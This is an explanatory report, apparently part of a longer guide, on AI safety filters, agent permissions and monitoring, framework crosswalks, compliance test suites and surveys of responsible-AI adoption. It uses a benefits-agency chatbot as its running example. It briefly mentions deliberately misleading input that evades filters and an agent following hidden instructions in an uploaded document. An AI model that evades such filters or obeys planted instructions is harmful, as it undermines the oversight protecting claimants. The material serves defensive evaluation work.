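Llama Guard's licence is also more restrictive than those of the other filters discussed here. Anyone can download the model, but the licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's criteria for open source because it requires users to follow Meta's use policy and companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

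OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 under an open-source licence. The operator supplies the policy each time the model runs. The model reasons through the policy, then returns a label and, if asked, the rule it applied and a short explanation. The agency could define an unsafe reply in its own terms and change that definition without retraining the model.

This flexibility has drawbacks. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version got 46.3% of an internal test right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 model. The test is strict because the model has to apply several policies at once, and an answer counts only if every label is correct. If a model judged five policies and had an independent 86% chance of getting each one right, it would score 47%. OpenAI found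 that extra policies reduce accuracy slightly, so the agency might do better to check self-harm separately.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. The model's written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so reviewers can't rely on it to explain why a message was flagged.

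Programmed rules are more predictable. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, lets developers add rules, called "rails", to a chatbot. Some rails call a classifier, while others follow fixed steps. Version 0.21.0 can check content, topic and attempts to bypass the safeguards at the same time, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. A later release distinguishes a message that broke a rule from a check that failed to run. The agency needs to know the difference because it has to decide in advance what happens when the filter fails. Letting every message through would leave claimants unprotected, and blocking them all would shut down the service.

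Osprey is a rules engine for large platforms. It checks events as they happen against conditions the operator wrote, then triggers an action. ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source online safety tools, maintains Osprey and names Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST in February 2025 with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

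Rules work well for exact conditions, such as a known phrase or more than 50 messages a minute from one account. They work poorly for indirect language, so Osprey can call gpt-oss-safeguard for ambiguous cases and log which rule triggered the call, along with the category and explanation the model returned.

| Design | Example | How to change a rule | Main weakness for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
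| Fixed categories | Llama Guard 4 | Rewrite the descriptions, or retrain for a reliable change | Its idea of an unsafe reply differs from the agency's |
| Operator's own policy | gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral | Edit the text | Accuracy depends on the wording, and the agency has to test each version |
| Programmed rules | NeMo Guardrails, Osprey | Edit the rules or settings | Fixed rules miss indirect language |

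The agency would probably want a combination, with rules for exact matches and a model that reads its own policy for everything else.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 messages, about three days' worth if each conversation contains one message. Of these, 100 show a risk of self-harm and need a person's attention (filter developers would call these "harmful"). The filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

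The filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Staff therefore receive 1,089 alarms, of which only about 8% are correct.

In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* the filter's recall (90% here) and *f* the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, then its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is

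*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The result is low because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless messages produces most of the alarms.

Reviewers would therefore get about 15 alarms an hour, day and night, with 11 false alarms for every real one. At two minutes each, they would fill half of one person's time on average. But keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five staff, and a queue would still build up at busy times. Someone who has just dismissed 20 false alarms may also read the next message less carefully.

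Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The error rates in the first and last rows below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| Middle (90% and 1%) | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| Low (97% and 5%) | 97 | 3 | 4,995 | 2% |

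A second filter can improve on all three. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages that might matter, then runs its slower model only on those. If the agency's first filter caught 95 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would pass on 5,090 messages. If the second model kept 95% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others, staff would receive about 590 alarms, 90 of them real. Staff would find the same number of people with little more than half the work.

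The agency can also set a different threshold for each action. Showing a crisis hotline number to somebody who doesn't need it does little harm, so a low score could trigger that. Alerting staff could require a higher score. ROOST's Coop, a free review console, could help staff sort those alerts.

None of this helps with the ten messages the filter missed, because reviewers see only the messages it flags. A random check of the 98,911 unflagged messages would rarely find one of the ten. The agency has to estimate the miss rate by testing the filter on messages it has written or collected, as it does with the chatbot before release.

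### Errors across languages and topics

The most directly comparable figures from 2025 and 2026 come from companies testing their own filters. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on replies and averaged the results over 13 of the filter's categories. In English, the filter caught 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Spanish, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%.

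Part of this gap could come from the threshold, since the filter flags less text in other languages, harmful or not. But its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, also falls, from 61% to 51%. An agency that launched the filter after testing it only in English would give weaker protection to claimants who write in other languages, and the filter's false alarm rate would not reveal the problem.

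Newer filters do better than older ones in Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, which compares several on the same multilingual tests. On one set of prompts, the F1 scores were 84.6% for Shieldstral, 83.0% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and 62.1% for Llama Guard 4. On another, they were 83.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard, 70.3% for Shieldstral and 43.9% for Llama Guard 4. Mistral has an interest in the results, although it published the ones where its own filter lost. It also warns that Shieldstral's reliability varies between languages and subjects.

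The agency shouldn't expect these scores in use, because F1 depends on how common harmful messages are. With the same error rates, the filter in the worked example would score 94% on a test in which half the messages were harmful, but 15% on the agency's real traffic.

There is less evidence about how well filters handle individual topics. Meta's averages, for example, don't show how well Llama Guard handles self-harm. Meta cautions that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require current facts that the filter lacks, and it recommends more complex systems where those risks matter most.

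Filters can also be unfair to the groups being discussed. François and colleagues describe how early versions of Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring abusive comments, rated comments containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as more toxic because those words often appeared in abuse in the training data. The tool also flagged more content in German than in other languages, so language errors can include excessive flagging as well as missed harm. At the agency, a similar fault could cause a filter to interrupt people's ordinary questions more often when they mention a disability or a psychiatric diagnosis.

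Their paper grew out of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Of the 20 filters they compared, 13 worked only in English. They also found no open, standard way to evaluate filters across languages and types of content, so each developer has to run its own tests. Shieldstral supports 12 languages, which is an improvement, but many benefits agencies serve people who speak others.

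People can also evade any of these filters on purpose. Meta and Mistral both acknowledge that deliberately misleading input can make their classifiers less reliable. Someone trying to get another person's records has a reason to do this, unlike a claimant in despair. The agency should therefore limit which records the chatbot can open, so that a message that gets past the filter can't do much damage.

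### Filters for agents that act

Those limits become more important if the chatbot starts submitting claims. A filter that checks only text might approve a polite, accurate reply while the agent changes the wrong person's bank details. François and colleagues also warn that individually harmless steps can cause harm together. Looking up a claim, editing an address and changing a bank account are all routine, but doing all three within a minute could be fraud. The researchers call for classifiers that examine the whole sequence, and for user approval before an agent does anything with serious consequences. Each extra check makes the agent slower and less independent.

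The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, promotes shared tools for this kind of control. It formed in late July 2026 and had more than 120 member organisations a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes enforcement as allowing, narrowing or blocking an action at the system it would affect. For the benefits agent, that system would be the claims database.

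NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes members' open-source tools, which cover different parts of the job:

- NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts what an agent can see and do, and Cisco's DefenseClaw adds automated security on top of it.
- Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing exact permissions.
- Red Hat's asago links an organisation's governance requirements to what its agents may do.
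- Uber's ADR reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt through its reasoning to the result, so that security staff can detect threats.

With a tool like Cedar, the agency could let the agent read only the signed-in claimant's records and forbid it to change a bank account without staff approval. Such a rule gives the same answer every time, and it is easier to write than a rule about despair because changing a bank account is a specific database event. But permissions don't check whether an allowed action is sensible, so an agent allowed to submit a claim could still submit one with the wrong income.

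Monitoring can also cause false alarms. ADR handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day at Uber, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce about 2,000 false alarms daily. Uber uses a quick first check and a deeper second one, much as OpenAI does with messages. NVIDIA's account includes no error rates for ADR or the other tools, so the agency would have to measure them itself.

The alliance's proposed SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) guidelines are about learning from failures rather than filtering. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August. Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, an independently governed body would look for recurring failures, and affected organisations would hear about them promptly. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. The proposal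 is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, which aims to learn from incidents rather than assign blame.

SAFE could eventually improve filters, because the draft proposes publishing detection rules, reusable tests and policies that software can read. If one agency's agent followed hidden instructions in an uploaded document, others could add a rule against the same attack before it reached them. For this to work, organisations would have to report failures they would rather keep quiet, and each agency would need someone to check that a borrowed rule doesn't also block genuine claims.

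## Connecting a guide's requirements to tests and records

The benefits agency now has a guide that lists outcomes, a test that measures the rate of unsafe replies, and a filter that blocks some of them. It still has to connect these so that a minister or an auditor can see which requirement a test result supports and why the agency decided to launch. Organisations make these connections in records and tables. They write some of the tables themselves and take others from standards bodies, companies and researchers.

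### From a tolerance to a launch decision

Three subcategories of NIST's guide connect the principle of safety to a decision about the chatbot. The agency sets its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and demonstrates that the remaining risk is within it (Measure 2.6). It then determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether "development or deployment should proceed" (Manage 1.1).

NIST's wording connects these steps loosely. Measure 2.6 refers to the risk tolerance, so it depends on Map 1.5, but Manage 1.1 mentions neither the tolerance nor a test result. Read literally, Manage 1.1 could be satisfied if an agency recorded that it decided to launch the chatbot because it shortens telephone queues. The agency should therefore make its own rule that the chatbot launches only if tests show a rate below the limit.

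Suppose the director sets the limit at 5% of the conversations that mention self-harm. This is lenient, since it allows 50 unsafe replies a month. The agency's test found 12 unsafe replies in 200, a rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 9.3%. The measured rate is above the limit, but the interval includes the limit, so the true rate could be above or below 5%. A test of this size would find 12 or more unsafe replies about 30% of the time if the true rate were exactly 5%, and 12 or fewer about 18% of the time if it were 8%.

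Under Measure 2.6, the agency must have "demonstrated" that the chatbot is safe, so an inconclusive result is not enough. But NIST doesn't specify a confidence level, so another agency could look only at the observed rate and launch after nine unsafe replies in 200, or 4.5%, on evidence that is hardly stronger. The Wilson interval falls entirely below 5% if there are three or fewer unsafe replies in 200, and entirely above 5% if there are 17 or more. Any number from four to 16 is inconclusive, and the agency should decide how it will treat such a result before it runs the test.

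Under Manage 1.3, an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The agency can also collect more evidence or narrow the chatbot's use.

| Option | What the agency would do | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test more | Run about 2,170 conversations, which would give a margin of about one point either way | The messages, scoring method and tools (Measure 2.1), and the new interval |
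| Mitigate | Rewrite the instructions or add an output filter, then test again | The planned response (Manage 1.3), the new version and its own test result |
| Narrow the use | Pass anyone who mentions distress to staff, and open the chatbot only when staff are on duty | The narrower scope (Map 3.3) and the process for human oversight (Map 3.5) |
| Transfer | Pay a crisis service to take over these conversations | The contract, and checks that the service responds in time (Manage 3.1) |
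| Accept | Launch anyway, or raise the limit | The reason, the executive responsible (Govern 2.3) and the risk left to claimants (Manage 1.4) |
| Avoid | Keep the chatbot offline | The decision not to proceed (Manage 1.1) and the alternative for claimants (Manage 2.1) |

Mitigation is the obvious choice, but it also requires a larger test. If a filter halved the unsafe rate to 3%, another 200 conversations would probably produce about six unsafe replies, which wouldn't settle whether the true rate is below 5%. At that rate, the agency would need about 460 conversations to bring the whole interval below 5%.

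Raising the limit is the option most open to abuse, so the record should show the old and new limits side by side, with the date of the test. Some kinds of transfer protect only the agency. For example, a contract that makes the model's supplier pay for failures would compensate the agency but not a claimant who got an unsafe reply.

### How people map one framework to another

If the agency also wants certification under ISO/IEC 42001, its staff will want to reuse this work. A mapping, often called a crosswalk, is a table that links one framework's requirements to another's.

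*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for creating a mapping. The method was written for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but it works for any text that people have to interpret. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of item it links, in which direction, and how complete it will be. The mapper then chooses a set of relationship types, tries them on a sample and asks other experts to review it. Finally, the mapper goes through the pairs one by one and records a reason for each link.

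The relationship types matter because "related" can mean almost anything.

| Relationship | Meaning | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Same meaning in different words | "We decide how much risk to accept and write it down" and Map 1.5 |
| Subset | One item contains everything in the other, and more | "Log conversations" and "log and review conversations" |
| Intersects | The items overlap, but each has something the other lacks | "Test and log replies" and "log and review replies" |
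| Supports | One item helps to achieve the other, in whole or in part | The 200-conversation test and Measure 2.6 |
| Crosswalk only | The items are related in some unspecified way | A pair of reference numbers |

The phrase "partly covers", common in such tables, could mean any of the middle three, and which one it means affects how much work remains. If the agency's rule is a subset of a requirement, the agency can keep the rule and add to it. If the two only intersect, some of the agency's work doesn't count towards the requirement. A mapper who uses "supports" can also say whether the supporting item is essential, is just one way to reach the goal, or has to come first. By these definitions, Map 1.5 "precedes" Measure 2.6, because the agency must set a risk tolerance before it can compare a risk with it.

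Whether two requirements count as "equivalent" depends on whether the mapper compares their wording or their meaning. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical NIST requirements about managing identities and credentials, one covering "users" and the other "individuals". The two only intersect when compared word for word, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

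A bare crosswalk leaves out all of this. It saves readers some searching, but Scarfone and colleagues point out that they still have to study both documents to learn how the items relate. If someone reduces a detailed mapping to a bare one by deleting a column, it takes an expert to restore the missing information.

Chaining mappings is even riskier. A test can overlap with an ISO control that overlaps with Measure 2.6 and still have nothing to do with Measure 2.6, because the two overlaps may involve different parts of the control.

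### What NIST's published mappings contain

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings between its AI guide and documents from Singapore, Japan, South Korea, international standards bodies and others. NIST staff check that each mapping reflects the guide accurately, links to a free resource and contains no advertising. A listing is not an endorsement, and it does not mean that either document fully covers the other.

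Microsoft supplied the mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST publishes. The mapping pairs Map 1.5 with clause 6.1.1, in the standard's section on planning for risks. It pairs Measure 2.6 with four items: risk assessment, event logs, monitoring, and verification and validation. It pairs Manage 1.1 with items on responsible development, responsible use, intended use, and verification and validation.

The four ISO items are sensible places to look, but the mapping doesn't specify how the items it links are related, and "equivalent" would be wrong for Measure 2.6. The ISO items are activities, whereas Measure 2.6 also requires a particular result. The agency could assess its risks, keep logs, monitor the chatbot and run tests, and still find an unsafe rate of twice its tolerance.

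The mapping also has small errors. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches, and item B.3.2 is titled "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the standard, so the agency should check each reference against the published text before giving the table to an auditor.

Two mappings to AI Verify show how much the level of detail matters. AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), built around 11 principles. The earlier mapping, from NIST (2023), maps whole categories. It links Measure 2, which contains 13 subcategories, to items under all 11 principles, so it is of little help to a reader who wants to know which items correspond to a single subcategory such as Measure 2.6.

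The later mapping, from NIST (2025), is much more detailed. It links the numbered actions in NIST's Generative AI Profile to numbered items in AI Verify. The seven actions under Measure 2.6 map to six items, three on safety and three on security. But 12 actions map to a single item, Safety 4.3.1. They include GV-1.3-002, on minimum performance thresholds, and GV-1.3-007, on halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. If the agency had completed only Safety 4.3.1, nobody could tell from the mapping whether it had set a threshold, planned a shutdown or done both.

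The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the 2023 mapping as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. This overstates what the mapping provides, which is a list of reference numbers. The AI Verify Foundation claims more modestly that the 2025 mapping will make it easier for businesses to meet their obligations in both countries.

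A mapping can show its limits more clearly without much extra work. NIST (2025) publishes a revised mapping between its own guide and ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to AI risk management. INCITS/AI, the US committee that takes part in international AI standards work, wrote the mapping and marked whether each match includes all of a clause's parts or only some. The committee also identified a clause, on communication and consultation, that matches nothing in NIST's guide.

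### Attaching tests to requirements

Some projects link requirements directly to software tests. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) does this for the EU AI Act. It takes the legal requirements under each of the Act's six ethical principles, such as transparency and technical robustness, restates them as technical properties of a language model, and matches those properties to existing tests. It also tags each requirement by the kind of model or system it applies to, so that users can skip the irrelevant ones.

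Some requirements are easy to test. For example, the Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. COMPL-AI tests this by giving the model 74 invented scenarios, some deliberately misleading, and asking yes-or-no questions that it should answer by saying it isn't human. The score is the share of correct answers.

Other requirements had no usable test. Guldimann and colleagues found that the principle of human agency and oversight imposes no technical requirement on the model alone, since oversight depends on the system and the people around it. They had no test for corrigibility, which in the Act means how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, because it lacks a clear technical definition and depends on other parts of the system. They also had no test for explainability, because a model's explanations of its own answers are not reliable enough.

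For interpretability, meaning whether people can make sense of a system's output, COMPL-AI substitutes a measure of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers but gets only 60 right, the gap is 20 percentage points. This measure helps a user decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't explain how the model reached it. Guldimann and colleagues judged many existing privacy tests simplistic and brittle, with inconclusive results.

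Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on 12 language models. Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models did poorly on fairness and diversity. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that none of the 12 fully complied with the Act. The tests can't establish that, because Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official audit software and that its results have no legal force. The suite also tests a model by itself. If the benefits agency gave its chatbot a human name and a friendly manner, a good score for the rented model would not show that the chatbot tells claimants it is an AI.

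COMPL-AI's developers are now rebuilding the suite on Inspect. They are replacing tests that have become too easy or may have appeared in models' training data, and adding the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. They also score several of the remaining tests differently. A supplier's old and new results may therefore not be comparable, even though both are labelled COMPL-AI.

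AI Verify combines software tests with checks on an organisation's processes. When Singapore launched the toolkit in 2022, it had software tests for only three of its 11 principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. For the others, companies answered questions and supplied documents. That is reasonable for accountability, since software can't establish who will answer for a mistake. Project Moonshot, a later open-source tool from the AI Verify Foundation, extends the testing to language models. It runs sets of standard questions and helps people attack a model by hand to find weaknesses.

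The Linux Foundation's Responsible Generative AI Framework covers more ground with less detail. Version 0.9, from March 2025, has nine dimensions:

1. human-centred and aligned
2. accessible and inclusive
3. robust, reliable and safe
4. transparent and explainable
5. accountable and rectifiable
6. private and secure
7. compliant and controllable
8. ethical and fair
9. environmentally sustainable

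LF AI & Data (2026), the part of the Linux Foundation behind the framework, published a table of 32 free and open-source tools that support these dimensions. Fourteen of the tools only evaluate systems, 11 only help to build them, and seven do both. The table lists Moonshot under six dimensions, COMPL-AI under five and Inspect under three.

A mark in the table shows that a tool has some use for a dimension, but not how much of the dimension it covers. Inspect has fewer marks than Moonshot, although a tester can write an Inspect test for almost anything. The agency could use the table to find tools worth trying, but a row full of marks does not mean the work on that dimension is finished. LF AI & Data does not endorse the tools it lists.

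### How a completed table can mislead

A passed test usually supports only part of a requirement. Most tables give Measure 2.6 a single row, but it contains at least six demands, and the agency's test of 200 conversations provides evidence for only some of them.

| Part of Measure 2.6 | Evidence from the 200 conversations |
|---|---|
| Regular evaluation for the safety risks already identified | One round of testing, for one risk |
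| Remaining risk within the tolerance | An unsettled result for self-harm, and nothing on wrong deadlines |
| Safe failure beyond the system's knowledge limits | None, unless some messages ask what the chatbot can't know |
| Reliability and robustness | Some, if the messages include spelling mistakes and indirect language |
| Real-time monitoring | None |
| Response times when the system fails | None, because this needs a drill with staff |

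Suppose the agency improves the chatbot and a larger test shows an unsafe rate clearly under 5%. If an employee then enters "Measure 2.6: passed" in a spreadsheet, a manager will see a completed requirement, although nobody has checked whether staff can take the chatbot offline at night. The employee could also use the published mappings to copy the result into the matching rows for ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify. The manager would then see three frameworks marked as satisfied based on a single test of one risk.

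Software makes such tables quicker to produce. An open-source toolkit added to the OECD's catalogue in August 2026 links test results to NIST's guide, the EU AI Act and a database of AI risks, and creates an audit trail for each release. This helps people find the evidence behind an entry, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

The agency can avoid most of this problem by giving each part of a requirement its own row. Each row should name the evidence, the system version and what remains untested. The risks that the agency records as unmeasured under Measure 1.1 belong in the same table. This table is more useful to the director than a tick next to "Measure 2.6" because it shows which parts of the requirement, such as response times, lack evidence.

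### Records for people outside the organisation

Claimants, buyers and researchers will rarely see an agency's internal table, so they depend on public documents such as model cards. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) describes these cards as presenting standard information about a model, including its intended use, performance, possible biases and the limits of its data.

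Developers decide what to put in a card, so cards can be hard to compare. NIST is trying to standardise them. In July 2026 it released a draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), with one template for datasets and one for models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that the templates could be a starting point for organisations that lack the resources to design their own.

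NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September. It plans to submit the final version to INCITS/AI, which could propose it as a new international standards project. Use of the templates would be voluntary, and the draft's "shall" requirements bind only organisations that claim to conform to it.

The templates cover only the model, defined as its architecture and parameters. They exclude filters that check the model's output, even when a supplier always delivers the two together. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) shows that whole systems were a possible part of the original topic. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting systems are less mature and that there is too little literature to build a standard on.

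The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, disagrees. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and it found several research frameworks for documenting systems. The benefits chatbot supports its argument, because a claimant's safety depends on the model, the agency's instructions, the guidance pages, the filter and the staff who take over. The supplier's model card would describe only the model. NIST may be right that it is too early for a standard, but the benefits agency can't wait for one before documenting its system.

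It could publish its own one-page record giving the model version, the date of the latest changes to the instructions and filter, the number of test conversations, the unsafe rate with its interval, the number of unscored replies, the limit and the name of the executive who approved the launch. The record should leave out the test messages, which must stay private. Amironesei and Dunietz recognise a similar conflict, since evaluation results that help a buyer judge a model can also help an attacker. They also list a trade-off between detail and freshness. A long document takes more work to update, so a short record updated with every release may serve claimants better.

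### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

Even an accurate record describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has pointed out that outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one in use. The website would look the same to a claimant if the agency's supplier replaced the model with a cheaper version, or if an engineer raised the filter's threshold to shorten the queue for staff.

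One remedy is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the model changes the code. The tester publishes the tested model's fingerprint, and an inspector with access to the live servers can calculate the fingerprint of the model running there and compare the two. An outsider without that access has to trust the operator that the model now answering claimants is the one that was tested.

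Hardware attestation reduces the need for trust. Some processors can calculate a fingerprint of the software they load and sign it with a key built into the chip. An outsider can then compare the signed fingerprint with the one in the test record. The outsider still has to trust the chip's maker, and the supplier has to run its model on suitable hardware. The check covers only what the operator includes in it, so if the agency's instructions and filter run on a different computer, they need an attestation too.

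A simpler method is for an independent tester to send new test conversations through the public website at unannounced times. This tests the whole system without the supplier's cooperation, but it can detect only large changes. If the unsafe rate rose from 6% to 12%, two tests of 200 conversations each would be just large enough to distinguish the change from chance. Tests of that size would usually miss a rise from 6% to 8%, which would mean 20 more unsafe replies a month. The agency could also require the supplier by contract to announce every model change, and the agency could then repeat the full test each time.

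## How widely the tools and guides are used

The benefits agency's director might reasonably ask who else uses these tools and guides before committing staff to them. Uptake here means using a tool in an organisation's work, not just knowing about it, downloading it or endorsing it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, the latest from August 2025.

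### What practitioners told researchers

Researchers interviewed practitioners in 106 of the studies, an average of 27 in each. They used surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people at work, and only two included controlled experiments. Most of the evidence is therefore what practitioners said about their own work.

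Before 2022, practitioners barely knew the open-source toolkits for fairness and explaining models, such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Researchers who wanted opinions on a tool often had to introduce it to participants during the study. Developers said they checked for bias only after a public incident or because one colleague cared about it.

Since 2023, more participants have said that they already use such tools, often to audit products. Some data scientists and product managers rewrote fairness checklist items to fit their existing procedures, and some developers customised explanation methods to highlight what mattered to their customers and colleagues. Two of the studies found practitioners building general guides, including NIST's, into their companies' practices.

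The trend is probably real, but the review does not show how large it is, because Deng and colleagues give no overall share of practitioners who use a toolkit or guide. The kinds of people studied may also have changed. Companies have created specialist jobs in responsible AI since the early studies, and people in those jobs are likely to use toolkits and to agree to be interviewed about them. If researchers interviewed ordinary developers in 2019 and fairness specialists in 2024, they would find more toolkit use even if no developer had changed habits.

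One study in the review avoids this problem. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is evidence that attitudes changed, but people can take ethics more seriously without using a toolkit.

Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, while 130 included people from the United States, by one of the review's counts. Another passage gives a much lower American share. Deng and colleagues left out studies that covered only public sector developers, so the benefits agency can learn little from the review about organisations like itself.

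### Surveys of organisations

Surveys can supply percentages, which interviews can't. Two surveys from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed senior executives for Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. Spisak, Greco and colleagues polled members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits. Meta and IBM lead the group's safety work.

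Three surveys are more recent. The software company OpenText sponsored Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of IT staff. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment. The third is a poll by ISACA, a professional association that sells training and credentials in AI auditing and security. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) describes the poll, and BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* (2026) reports the poll's figures on company policies.

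| Survey | Who answered | When | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | Executives at 1,000 organisations | February to March 2024 | How fully organisations carry out measures against AI risks | Clear progress, but gaps between plans and practice |
| Spisak and colleagues | 110 respondents from the AI Alliance | 2024 | Reasons for safety work, and what is missing | Importance of safety about 8 out of 10; better safety tests the top request |
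| Ponemon Institute | 1,878 IT and IT security staff | November 2025 | Use of NIST's guide or an ISO framework | NIST only 27%, ISO only 30%, both 22%, neither 21% |
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations | December 2025 to January 2026 | Maturity of responsible AI practices, on four levels | Average of 2.3, up from 2.0 in 2025 |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 digital trust professionals | 2026 | Whether the organisation has a formal AI policy | 38% do, up from 28% in 2025; 25% have no active policy |

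Only Ponemon's results in the table mention NIST's guide by name. Of the people who answered, 49% said their organisation uses NIST's guide, either alone or with the other framework. But it isn't clear who answered. In the report's text, Ponemon presents these percentages as shares of the 43% of respondents whose organisations take a risk-based approach to AI, which would mean that only about 21% of the whole sample use NIST's guide. The text also gives the share using at least one of the frameworks as 72%, although the answers add up to 79%.

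The lower figure is easier to believe. Only 38% of the organisations in ISACA's poll have a formal AI policy, so it would be odd if half of all organisations used a guide whose first function is largely about setting policies. This is only a rough check because the two samples differ.

Even 21% could be too high. Only about 3% of the people Ponemon approached were in the final sample, and those interested in AI governance may have been more likely to reply. Ponemon also screened out anyone whose organisation had no plans to adopt AI. The question about frameworks had no "unsure" option, though the questions just before and after it, on risk-based approaches and threat response, did. A network engineer who didn't know which guide the legal department followed therefore had to guess or skip it.

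Ponemon's result for ISO is even harder to interpret. Ponemon asked about an "ISO framework for AI systems using machine learning". That is nearly the title of ISO/IEC 23053, which describes how such systems work. Some respondents probably had in mind ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that auditors certify organizations against, but nobody can tell how many. A count of certificates would be firmer evidence, since an outside auditor has to issue each one, but a bank that certified one small team would count the same as a bank that certified all its AI work.

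McKinsey's maturity scores don't measure use of published guides, since a company can score well without using any. McKinsey also sells advice on raising the score. The rise from 2.0 to 2.3 could reflect better practice or a different mix of companies. Only about 30% of the organisations reached level three or higher in strategy, governance or controls on AI agents.

In their published scoring method, Reuel and colleagues scored specific safeguards by having executives choose the risks relevant to their company, then counting only the measures against those risks. A company that recognised one risk and fully carried out four of the five measures against it would score 80 out of 100. A company that recognised six risks and fully carried out 12 of 30 measures would score 40, despite carrying out three times as many. The sample also leaned towards companies that had identified AI risks or expected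 regulation within five years, which probably made the results look better than those of companies in general.

### Stars, downloads and contributors

Code libraries leave public traces that guides don't. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and its companion collection had over 200 ready-made tests. A contributor is anyone whose change the maintainers accepted, from Duong, with 56 changes, to someone who corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions. Contributors have at least worked with the code, so each one is decent evidence of use. But most users of a library never contribute to it, and the number of contributors doesn't measure how many users there are.

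Download counts don't reliably show how many people use a library. A package site typically adds one to the count each time a computer fetches the library, whether a person or an automated system requested it. Suppose the benefits agency's engineers have their test system reinstall Inspect on three machines whenever somebody edits the chatbot's instructions, which happens 20 times a working day. That team would generate about 1,300 downloads a month. If another ministry downloaded the library once and copied it to 50 analysts over its own network, it would add only one. Security scanners and people who install another package that depends on the library can also increase the total.

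A GitHub star is even weaker evidence of use. It works like a bookmark that anyone with an account can add without downloading anything, and it stays in the count after the person loses interest.

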